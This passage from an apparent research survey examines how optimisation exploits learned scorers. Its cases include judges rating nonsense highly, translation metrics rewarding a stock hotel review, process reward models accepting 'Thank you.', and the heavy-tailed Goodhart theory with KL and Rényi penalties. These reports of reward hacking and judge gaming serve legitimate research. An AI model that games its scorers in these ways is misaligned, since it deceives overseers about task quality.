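The literary version of this failure has persisted across several generations of models. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, describes tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked GPT models to rate the literary quality of each out of 10.

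The most extreme variations were close to meaningless. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and goes on to describe photons that whisper prayers. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated such nonsense above the plain sentences, whether or not they reasoned before answering.

The comparison with plain sentences is weak evidence against the models, since three flat statements about a man in the rain have no great literary merit either. A reader could reasonably give them 3 out of 10 and the nonsense 4. Heilig's other finding is stronger evidence. When he added nonsense of this kind to an argument, the models' assessment of the argument became sometimes more favorable and sometimes less, though the addition should have no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

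Published tests of this kind also become less reliable over time. Heilig described a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI adjusted the model to recognise them, but the phrases could also have entered the training data with other internet text. In either case, a better score on the old phrases would not show that the model's underlying taste had changed, and Heilig's newer tests suggest that it hadn't.

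More structured grading gives a more reassuring result, at least on finished works. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) had a language model assess texts separately for cultural critique, emotional depth and philosophical depth, with several rounds of reflection and a separate check. Canonical works scored highest, followed by pulp fiction and then text written by language models. The differences were more than 2.4 standard deviations for cultural and philosophical depth, and 1.68 for emotional depth.

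This shows that a judge can sort texts sensibly when they differ in many ways at once. It doesn't show that the judge would accurately rate a text written to get a high score from it. The judge's ratings may also partly reflect recognition of the books, because canonical works and praise for them are common in language models' training data.

### Would people do better?

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in Heilig's research, agreed that nonsense can distort a model's judgement. But he told AFP he wasn't sure people are so different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots.

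*Technologies of Literature* discusses a November 2024 article in Scientific Reports in which non-expert readers generally preferred poems that an AI had written in the style of famous poets to poems by the poets themselves. They said the AI's poems were easier to understand. Labels also influence readers. According to *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), readers in earlier studies rated the same article as less meaningful, competent and trustworthy if they believed a machine had written it. As the paper's title indicates, language models also prefer human authors.

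The two sets of biases sometimes differ, though. The poetry readers rewarded clarity, while the GPT models rewarded text that nobody can understand. Shevlin is right that people are also fallible, but a judge with different biases is still a poor substitute for them because it will select text they would have rejected.

The models may still have learned their taste from people. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* argues that the mannered style of AI fiction probably comes from training in which raters with little preparation chose between samples. A phrase such as "the whispering echo of a granite conundrum" sounds impressive to someone who reads it quickly and doesn't ask what it means. On this account, the model learned a few simple tricks that worked on such readers. The argument is about models that write fiction, but a judge trained on similar choices could pick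 up the same taste. Heilig's nonsense would then exaggerate something people like in small amounts, much as a 4,000-word answer exaggerates a reasonable preference for detail.

A bias that people share can still do more harm in a language model, because one model can judge many more texts. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation" and gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions. If a journal gives every submission to one model that favors ornate prose, that bias affects all of them, whereas a human referee's bias affects only the papers that referee reads. Authors can also test many drafts on that model and submit the one it scores highest.

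## Do translation metrics, image scorers and other learned graders behave the same way?

Learned scorers also grade translations and pictures, choose web pages for training data and check mathematical solutions one step at a time. These scorers differ in their inputs and in what people trained them to score, so a failure that appears in several of them is unlikely to come only from how developers build reward models for chatbots.

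### One hotel review for every sentence

For years, researchers graded machine translation with BLEU, a formula that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human-written one, called the reference. Learned metrics such as Google's BLEURT and Unbabel's COMET instead predict the rating a person would give, and their scores match human ratings more closely than BLEU's do. BLEURT takes the translation and the reference as input, but not the original sentence.

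In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ordinary translation models to score well on six metrics, one metric at a time. The models proposed 12 translations of each sentence, and the training made the high-scoring ones more likely.

When trained to maximize BLEURT, the English-to-German model largely stopped translating. Its two most common outputs were nearly identical German hotel reviews, which praise the location and the staff and contain the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit". Together they made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. The BLEURT score rose 15% during training, while BLEU fell to zero. BLEURT scores run roughly from 0 to 1, and the hotel review scored 0.87 when the reference translation was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a".

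The model's outputs were much less varied than the human translations, which had an entropy of 11.55 bits, meaning practically no two were the same. The model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about as much variety as a set of 96 equally common sentences.

Another metric, BARTScore, grades a translation by the probability that a language model assigns to it. A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore produced outputs that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. When trained on a variant of the metric, the model learned a fixed suffix that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

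The hotel review probably came from the translation model's training data, which contained many similar reviews, so the model could produce it easily. BLEURT didn't penalise the review, and Yan and colleagues suspect this is because BLEURT's own training data overlaps with the translation data.

The researchers also trained on a version of UniTE, another learned metric, that uses only the translation and the reference. BLEU fell by about a third, but the training did not collapse. BLEURT doesn't use the original sentence either, so that alone probably doesn't explain why training on BLEURT collapsed.

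BLEURT failed only when the models translated out of English. In the three directions into English, its score peaked within 550 training steps, and the other metrics did not drop sharply. In the three out of English, its score kept rising for 1,400 to 5,750 steps while the other metrics dropped sharply. Combining BLEURT with a second metric restored the full variety of the English-to-German outputs.

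Yan and colleagues checked quality by reading outputs and comparing the metrics with one another. They acknowledge that they could therefore have missed a fault that all the metrics share.

### The wrong year and the wrong name

COMET did well in these experiments, but a different search revealed a less obvious weakness. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used a model to generate 100 translations of each sentence. It then scored each translation with COMET, using the others as references, and kept the one with the highest average score.

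The highest-scoring translations were mostly sensible, but some contained factual errors. One translation from German has a musician leaving a band in 1980 instead of 1970, and another changes the name of Algeria's president from Tebboune to Tebboene. In such cases, most of the 100 candidates had the right number or name.

Amrhein and Sennrich counted how many numbers were wrong in translations selected with different metrics. The error rate was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++ (which counts shared characters as well as words), 7.2% with a 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version.

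To find out why, they made small changes to good translations and measured how far the 2020 version's score fell. Each change either altered one character in a number, a name or an ordinary noun, or replaced the whole item. The table gives the average fall, first with the 100 machine translations as references and then with two human translations.

| What they changed | Machine references | Human references |
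|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| Ordinary noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |

An error in a noun lowered the score about six times as much as an error in a number with machine references, and about five times as much with human ones. Swapping a single digit for another lowered the score by only 0.011 to 0.024, while the scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by an average of 0.111. A slightly better choice of words can therefore raise the score more than a wrong year lowers it.

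Retraining only partly fixed this. The researchers put deliberate errors in numbers and names into about 61,000 translations, lowered their ratings, and added them to the original 640,000 examples. Translations chosen with the retrained version had fewer wrong numbers and names, but those chosen with the better of the two word-counting formulas had fewer still of both, in both directions between German and English. The researchers suspect that the language model underneath COMET represents different numbers, and different rare names, in much the same way.

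This weakness does more harm when COMET chooses among many candidates than when it only grades translations, because an ordinary translation system produces fewer of these errors. Yan and colleagues did not count wrong numbers separately, so their results don't contradict this.

These versions of BLEURT and COMET are several years old, and newer metrics may not have the same faults. Developers can test any newer metric in the same way, since the method needs only the metric and a supply of varied translations.

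### How rare patterns take over

A policy can learn to exploit a pattern in even a very accurate scorer. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether each word of a Chinese-to-English translation was free of errors, using translations in which experts had marked the mistakes. The experts had marked no error in 98.3% of the ellipses, perhaps because ellipses are easy to translate.

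The researchers then used the classifier to train a translation model. More than three quarters of its translations eventually contained an ellipsis, and its BLEU score started at 23.1 but then stayed at or below 21.0. In another run, the favoured token was "conduct", which is rare but seldom marked as an error. In one output, 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus.

It is hard to tell in such cases how much data it takes to cause the problem, so Pang and colleagues also used sudoku, where a program can check every answer. They trained a classifier on a million completed grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. The grids labelled valid included 500 that were actually invalid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did.

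The classifier was 99.3% accurate on new grids from the same source, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. A policy trained to complete grids soon ended about 85% of them with a 7. Judging by the average score, about 85% of the grids were valid, but the true share stayed below 15%.

A second policy learned to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, and completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. The bad labels were too rare to matter much for imitation, but they ruined the reinforcement learning because the policy trained that way could find the pattern they rewarded and repeat it.

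Another experiment used only correct labels, but every training grid ended in 1. The classifier's score was unreliable for kinds of grid missing from the training data. It accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another digit, but only one of 1,000 that ended in 1.

The same gap appeared in a summarisation task. The scorer was a classifier trained to judge whether a summary was faithful to an article, and the shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long. After training against this classifier, the policy produced summaries of at most two tokens over 90% of the time. These summaries are useless, though they may be faithful, because a summary with so little content can hardly contradict the article.

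BLEURT had a gap of this kind too. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data were highly repetitive, meaning more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations of long sentences an average score of 42.7, and those with little repetition 42.3. As training raised the BLEURT score, translations of long sentences became more repetitive.

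### Static that looks like a lion

Image classifiers produced the first well-known examples of extreme scores for unrecognisable inputs. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and a smaller network that recognised handwritten digits.

The search imitated evolution by making random changes to images and keeping, for each class, the image to which the network assigned the highest confidence. One version changed individual pixels and produced images that looked like television static. The other changed a small formula that generated the colours of the whole image, and produced stripes, curves and repeated shapes.

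Both versions soon found images that look nothing like digits but that the digit network classified with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across classes was 21.6%, though 45 classes had an image above 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, similar to AlexNet's confidence for natural photographs.

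Many of the patterned images contain a feature typical of their class. The "starfish" is orange on blue, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Viewers who know the class can often see the connection, but Nguyen and colleagues judge that nobody would guess the class from the image alone. When they removed some of the repeated shapes, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had been adding to the score in those cases.

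This happens partly because the classifier divides a total probability of 100% among its 1,000 classes, with no option for "none of these". During training it only had to learn to tell starfish from the other 999 classes, and orange on blue may be enough for that, even without five arms.

The search could have produced better pictures. On a website called PicBreeder, people had evolved images with the same kind of formula by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet often recognised what they had made. The automatic search probably didn't reach such pictures because it could get a high score without them.

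Averaging the confidence of several networks helped only a little. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with three networks of different designs, the search still found images that scored above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

The researchers added the fooling images to the training data as a new class, retrained the networks and searched again. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference for the digit network, but one round lowered AlexNet's median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the new class, so it had mostly learned to spot the style of images this kind of formula produces.

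### Drawings and written numbers

Image generators changed what the highest-scoring images look like, because a search can start from a model that already produces good images. Black, Janner and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on several scores in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

One score came from an aesthetics predictor, a simple model trained on 176,000 human ratings of images from 1 to 10. As the generator was trained on this score, its pictures of animals changed from realistic images to artistic drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63. The raters had given their highest marks mostly to artworks, so the predictor had probably learned to give higher scores to images that look like artworks. Whether the drawings are worse depends on whether the user wanted a photograph of a wolf or just a nice picture.

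A second score measured how well a picture matched its prompt. LLaVA, a language model that can read images, described the picture, and another program compared the description with the prompt. Training on this score worked well for odd requests such as a dolphin riding a bike, which the original generator had never drawn successfully. The pictures also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator had seen animals doing human activities mostly in cartoons, or that simple drawings are easier for LLaVA to describe.

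The same score failed when the prompts asked for a specific number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the requested number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. In one example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. The scoring program received only LLaVA's description, not the picture itself, so a picture that misled LLaVA could still score well.

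Black and colleagues judged by eye when each model began to deteriorate and picked the last version before that point, so most of the examples they show are from before the worst of the decline. They did not set out to measure overoptimisation, but they did run one comparison between two learned scorers, training the generator on ImageReward, a model of human preferences for images, and checking the results with the aesthetics predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetics score began to drop within 25,000 scored images, though not severely.

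These results show what a search can find, but the networks and image generators are old, so the results are not good estimates of how often current image scorers fail.

### Choosing web pages too strictly

Developers also use scorers to choose the web pages that a language model learns from. No policy is optimized against the scorer here, since people wrote the pages without knowing about the filter. Gao (2021) found in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that strict selection can still cause harm.

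The filter was a simple classifier trained to tell ordinary web pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. It gives each page a score between 0 and 1, higher for pages that resemble the collection. Gao followed the method that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which does not cut pages off at a fixed score. It keeps each page at random with a probability of

(2 − score)^(−α)

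A higher α makes the filter stricter. With α = 1, a page scoring 0.9 has a 91% chance of staying and one scoring 0.1 has a 53% chance. With α = 8, the chances are 47% and 0.6%. On Gao's data, the filter discarded 41% of pages with α = 1 and 93% with α = 8.

Gao made training sets at six levels of filter strictness, each 40 gigabytes, so that stricter filtering didn't mean less training data. He trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested the models on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. The best level differed between tasks, but it was almost never the strictest. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 had discarded 98.7% of pages, more than any of Gao's.

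Gao ran a second test that suggests why, using another classifier to measure what share of the kept documents resembled text from books. That share stayed level until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, and then dropped sharply. Documents resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. If the filter had been selecting for quality in general, the share of book-like documents should have risen as the filter got stricter, because low-quality web text doesn't resemble books.

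Strict filtering made the collection as a whole too similar to OpenWebText2, even if each page that passed was good.

Filtering can still help. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several kinds of quality filter and got the best results with the same simple type of classifier. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes one for Arabic web pages, along with a set of texts that people labelled as high or low quality. Gao expected the best level of strictness to vary with the classifier, the data and the task, so developers have to find it by training and testing models.

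### Nonsense that earns top marks for an essay

Automated essay graders had the same weakness before large language models existed. Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, showed this with BABEL, a program that writes grammatical nonsense. Engadget (2014) reported that its essays could score 90% or better, and quoted the sentence "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." According to Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, the graders estimate quality from measurable features that stand in for good writing, and a student could insert these into any essay, however incoherent. His web page *BABEL Generator* lists e-rater, made by the testing company ETS, among the systems that gave the nonsense high scores. E-rater supplied one of the two scores for each essay in the Graduate Record Exam, a graduate school entrance test. In *Developing an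 e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), ETS researchers showed that a grader can flag BABEL's essays without affecting honest ones, but warned that such essays are only one way to game the system. Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because he had built BABEL for research and students could not use it.

### "Thank you." as a mathematical proof

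A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on mathematical solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. Their model was among the best available at finding the first error in a solution. When it chose the best of 1,024 answers that another model had written to problems from the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.6%.

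The same scorer failed quickly in reinforcement learning when a policy was trained in the usual way, to maximise the sum of its step scores. The run collapsed after 25 training steps, and the policy's average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by training step 80.

The policy had learned to plan without solving anything. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use and never put in a number. Planning steps tended to get high scores, while calculations could get low ones.

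Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that the worst step determines the value of a response. An invented example shows what this does and doesn't fix:

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Solution with an error | 1, 1, 0.5, −1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Long plan, no solution | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| One harmless sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

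Each extra planning step adds a point with the sum but nothing with the minimum. With the minimum, however, a single harmless sentence scores as high as the long plan and higher than the correct solution.

The real training run went much the same way. With the minimum, the policy improved for a long time and reached an average of 49.3, but at about step 270 it too collapsed and began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error and would be harmless as one step among many. The language-model judge that accepted the single word "Solution" made a similar mistake, even though it was given the complete response.

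The scorer treated each blank line as the end of a step, and one version of the training method penalised responses with more steps. The policy also learned to leave out blank lines, so that its whole solution counted as one step. In one such response, it calculated the length of a line in a triangle as √545, when the correct answer is 30.

Also rewarding correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, with only step scores on the rest, helped a great deal. Training was stable, and the average rose to 53.3, compared with 48.3 when the policy was rewarded only for correct answers, on all 8,000 problems.

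This combination still failed in a run on a different base model with the step scores doubled. The policy began to write long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer, and its accuracy collapsed within five training steps. Giving repetitive responses no reward for correctness helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition check missed.

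### Which failures recur?

In the most common failure, a feature that correlated with good scores in the training data becomes the goal. This happened with features as different as ellipses, artistic style, orange on blue, planning steps and resemblance to pages shared on Reddit. The scorers had learned from ratings, marked errors or simple class labels, so the failure doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula or on comparing pairs of answers.

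Outputs that ignore the task are also widespread. The hotel review, the two-token summaries and "Thank you." resemble the stories that all ended at a wedding. Such outputs are more likely to score well when the scorer mainly penalizes errors, because an output with almost no content can contain almost no errors.

Other failures depend on how a particular scorer works. Writing "sixx ttutttas" in an image raises its score only if part of the scoring process reads text in images. Hiding a solution in one long step works only if the scorer divides responses into steps. Amrhein and Sennrich tested only one metric and one pair of languages, so COMET's insensitivity to wrong numbers may be less unusual than it looks.

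As with text reward models, whether the highest-scoring outputs make sense to people seems to depend more on where the search starts than on the type of scorer. A search that started from noise found static that AlexNet classified with confidence. Searches that started from Stable Diffusion and the translation models, which could already produce normal outputs, ended with attractive drawings and a hotel review. The main exception is an output that repeats a real word, "Mallorca!", a dozen times.

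## Do a scorer's errors dominate at the top of its range?

A simple model treats an output's score as a sum:

score = V + X

Here V is an output's true quality and X is the scorer's error on it. The true quality of the highest-scoring outputs depends on how often the scorer makes large errors and on which outputs it makes them.

Suppose that quality V and error X are independent, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An output with a score of 4 then has an expected quality of 2, and error accounts for the other 2 points on average. An output with a score of 6 has an expected quality of 3. Half of a high score is therefore error on average, but expected quality still rises with the score. An output that scores 4 is better than one that scores 3 only about 69% of the time.

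### Rare large errors and common small ones

Suppose that quality is again standard normal and that two scorers measure it exactly, except that each adds a bonus to some outputs regardless of their quality. The first adds 10 points to one output in 1,000, and the second adds 1 point to 5% of outputs. The table shows the share of outputs above each score that received the bonus, and the average quality of all outputs above that score.

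| Score above | With 10-point bonus | Average quality | With 1-point bonus | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 27% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.9 | 47% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.1 | 69% | 3.6 |

With the 10-point bonus, about ten of 10,000 outputs score near 10, while the best of the others scores about 4. The outputs that score above 4 are therefore little better than random ones.

The 1-point bonus leaves no visible gap in the scores. Most outputs scoring above 4 have the bonus, so errors dominate in that sense, but all outputs scoring above 4 have a quality above 3. Average quality keeps rising with the score and reaches 3.6, compared with 4.2 for a perfect scorer.

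A small search would probably miss the 10-point bonus. The chance that at least one of n draws has it is about 1% for n = 10, 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of their rankings, best-of-n gives nearly the same results with both until n approaches 1/δ.

### When large errors are too common

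Log-normal errors are heavy-tailed, because their chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, while normal errors are light-tailed.

*When Is Goodhart Catastrophic*, a 2023 blog post that later became a paper, explains why the difference matters. Suppose the quality V and the error X add up to 6. If both are normally distributed, an even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 6. If their densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, the uneven split is 2.8 times as likely as the even one. For a total of 100, the uneven split is 63 times as likely. With these heavy tails, a very high score usually comes from one extreme term and one ordinary term. If large errors are more common than equally large differences in quality, the extreme term is nearly always the error.

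In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove theorems about this for outputs that score above a threshold. They assume that the error is independent of quality and meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected outputs then returns to the average of all outputs, a result they call catastrophic Goodhart.

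If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs grows without limit. This theorem also assumes independence.

Exponential errors are the borderline case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses them for a quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the threshold increases, average quality rises at first and then stays constant. With power-law errors, which have much heavier tails, average quality rises and then falls back to where it started.

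These theorems describe a limit that a real search may never approach. The 10-point bonus counts as light-tailed because no error exceeds 10. Quality eventually recovers, since an output can score above 12 only if it has the bonus and a quality above 2. But only one output in about 44,000 scores that high, and a search that stops at a score of 4 finds mostly random outputs.

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with errors drawn from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell before n reached 512. With 30, quality was still rising at n = 512, even though that distribution is also technically heavy-tailed.

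### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can't guarantee good results if the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed. For any such policy, there is another with an arbitrarily high average score whose KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily close to zero.

To construct it, choose a high score t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities of outputs on each side of t unchanged. This adds at least about c points to the average. If q is the original probability of scoring above t, the KL divergence is roughly

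(c/t) · ln((c/t)/q)

With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks towards zero as t increases. The table shows the divergence needed to raise the average by about 10 points for three kinds of tail.

| Original chance of scoring above t | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−√t), heavy | 0.26 nats | 0.01 nats |
| exp(−t), exponential | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
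| exp(−t²/2), roughly normal | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy's outputs are almost the same as before, except that one in 100,000 scores over a million. Their average quality barely changes, provided that quality itself is light-tailed.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model on a reward with an artificial error that depended on how often "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model's answers were reasonable but contained "the" more often than usual. Later answers consisted largely of "the", and the score passed a billion, even though the training software was adjusting the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward would have prevented this.

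For light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence limits how far the average score can rise. If quality and error are also independent and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

### What independence assumes

The reassuring theorems all require independence, meaning that an excellent answer and a worthless one are equally likely to receive any given error. The theorem about the KL penalty's failure does not require this. A reader commenting on the 2023 post objected that proxies usually fail in particular circumstances instead. For example, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike models of people than real people.

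Even normally distributed errors can do harm if their spread depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with a quality between −1 and 1, but is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality. If all outputs had the larger error, expected quality would be a fifth of the score and would grow with it indefinitely. Removing the error from the best outputs puts a limit on expected quality, because almost every extreme score then comes from outputs with a quality between −1 and 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best outputs in that range need the least error to reach a given score.

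Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, when errors are normally distributed, expected quality approaches the level of quality with the most variable errors as the score increases. If that level is below average, a large enough search does worse than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse outputs. Selecting ever higher scores then lowers average quality without limit.

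Wrong answers can also dominate the highest scores when answers are simply right or wrong, even if correct answers score higher on average. Suppose half of the answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. Correct answers then make up 64% of those scoring above 2, half of those above 3, and only 7% of those above 5.

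Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, looked for this pattern in real scores. For each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model, they scored 10,000 responses with six leading reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. In some settings, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased.

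The highest-scoring responses seem to be worse than average only occasionally. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than responses overall. All six involved writing code. For one 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share that worked by 16.5 percentage points.

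### What the scores of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores. If a model's scores are light-tailed, its errors probably are too, since quality would otherwise have to cancel out the errors at the extremes. They tested a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant and a 7-billion-parameter Starling model.

Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The small model's scores were close to a normal distribution. Starling's had a somewhat heavier upper tail, with one outlier, and the tests were inconclusive on whether it was heavy in the strict sense. Starling also scored 16,000 outputs of up to 133 tokens from Meta's Llama 2 chat model. These scores were roughly normal, with a longer lower tail. Kwa and colleagues give this result more weight because the policies developers train start out writing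 like Llama rather than producing random tokens.

They then ran a gradient-guided token search on Starling for 1,000 rounds. The best string it found scored only 2.24, and Llama's probability of writing it was about exp(−1,340). Over 133 tokens, that averages about one in 24,000 per token, only slightly higher than the one in 32,000 for a token picked at random from Llama's vocabulary.

A policy would gain very little from such a string. If it wrote the string 1% of the time and behaved like Llama otherwise, its KL divergence from Llama would be about 13.35 nats. The paper gives the gain in average score as 0.0257, but the figures in its own formula, a top score of 2.2377 and a baseline of 0.3329, give 0.019. The printed result would be right if the baseline were −0.3329. A policy with the same divergence could instead draw all its outputs from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's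 own.

### Why sampling can miss the highest scores

The sampled scores probably looked light-tailed because they came mostly from many small differences between broadly similar outputs, and sums of many small influences tend towards a normal distribution. A sample of this size contains little information about anything much rarer than one output in 16,000. A kind of output that Llama writes once in a million times has less than a 2% chance of appearing in it. If a kind of failure doesn't appear, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs less than once in about 5,300 outputs.

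The random sequences don't close this gap. Random strings also scored badly on the Skywork reward model, but a stronger search later found gibberish that averaged above +40 on it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search every possible string and that a better search might find a heavy tail.

Whether a reward model's scores have heavy tails therefore also depends on the source of the text, which changes during training. A KL penalty still discourages the policy from writing any single very unlikely string. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal policy would often write a string as improbable as Starling's best one only if it scored about 134 points above ordinary text. With a weight of 0.01, 13 points would be enough. A large family of high-scoring strings could make up much of the policy's output at lower scores, because their probabilities add up.

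Light-tailed, independent errors can't explain the fall in quality in the overoptimisation experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, since optimising for high error may activate features of the reward model that are associated with poor answers.

### Penalties that work with heavy tails

The KL divergence fails under heavy tails because it barely increases when a rare output becomes far more likely but remains rare. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. The order-2 version squares the factor by which the policy has changed each output's probability, averages the squares over the original model's outputs and takes the logarithm.

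In the heavy-tailed example in the table above, increasing t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.26 to 0.01 nats but raises the order-2 Rényi divergence from 22 to 977.

Zhang, Li and colleagues consider scores whose chance of lying more than x from the average falls roughly like exp(−(x/C)^θ). C sets the scale, and θ is 2 for a normal distribution, 1 for an exponential one and less than 1 for heavy tails. They prove that a policy at Rényi divergence D from the original can raise its average score by at most

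C · (2^(1/θ) · (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where c is a constant that depends on θ and the order of the divergence. With θ = 1/2, the limit grows with the square of D, which is fast but finite. The same reasoning limits best-of-n, whose average score can grow no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). Best-of-n therefore can't produce the unlimited scores that a KL limit allows, because it never makes an output more than n times as likely.

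In one set of experiments, researchers made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256. This doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n would choose the same responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores. As training went on, the score from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties.

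They saw a similar contrast when they trained a policy to find high-scoring nonsense. That result is harder to interpret, because the measure of quality was another reward model scoring possibly meaningless strings. In both experiments, the Rényi penalties had the same weight as the KL penalty. For a given change in the policy, the Rényi divergences they used are never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stricter penalty.

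The bound also limits only the score. A policy could stay within it and still get its entire gain from errors. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) limits the loss of quality directly, without assuming independence. Measure score and quality in standard deviations from their averages under the original policy, and let r be the correlation between them there. Then

gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

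The χ² divergence is the average of squared factors used in the order-2 Rényi divergence, minus 1. For best-of-n it equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, the formula guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.71 standard deviations at n = 10, but only 0.11 at n = 50. At n = 100 the lower bound is negative, so the formula does not rule out a fall in quality.

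## Does an extreme score show that the reason for the score has changed?

Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) traces how a small language model's score on a test rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps of one training run. The model had learned a style of answer that its judge overrated. This is the clearest case in which an extreme score revealed that a new feature was earning the high scores.

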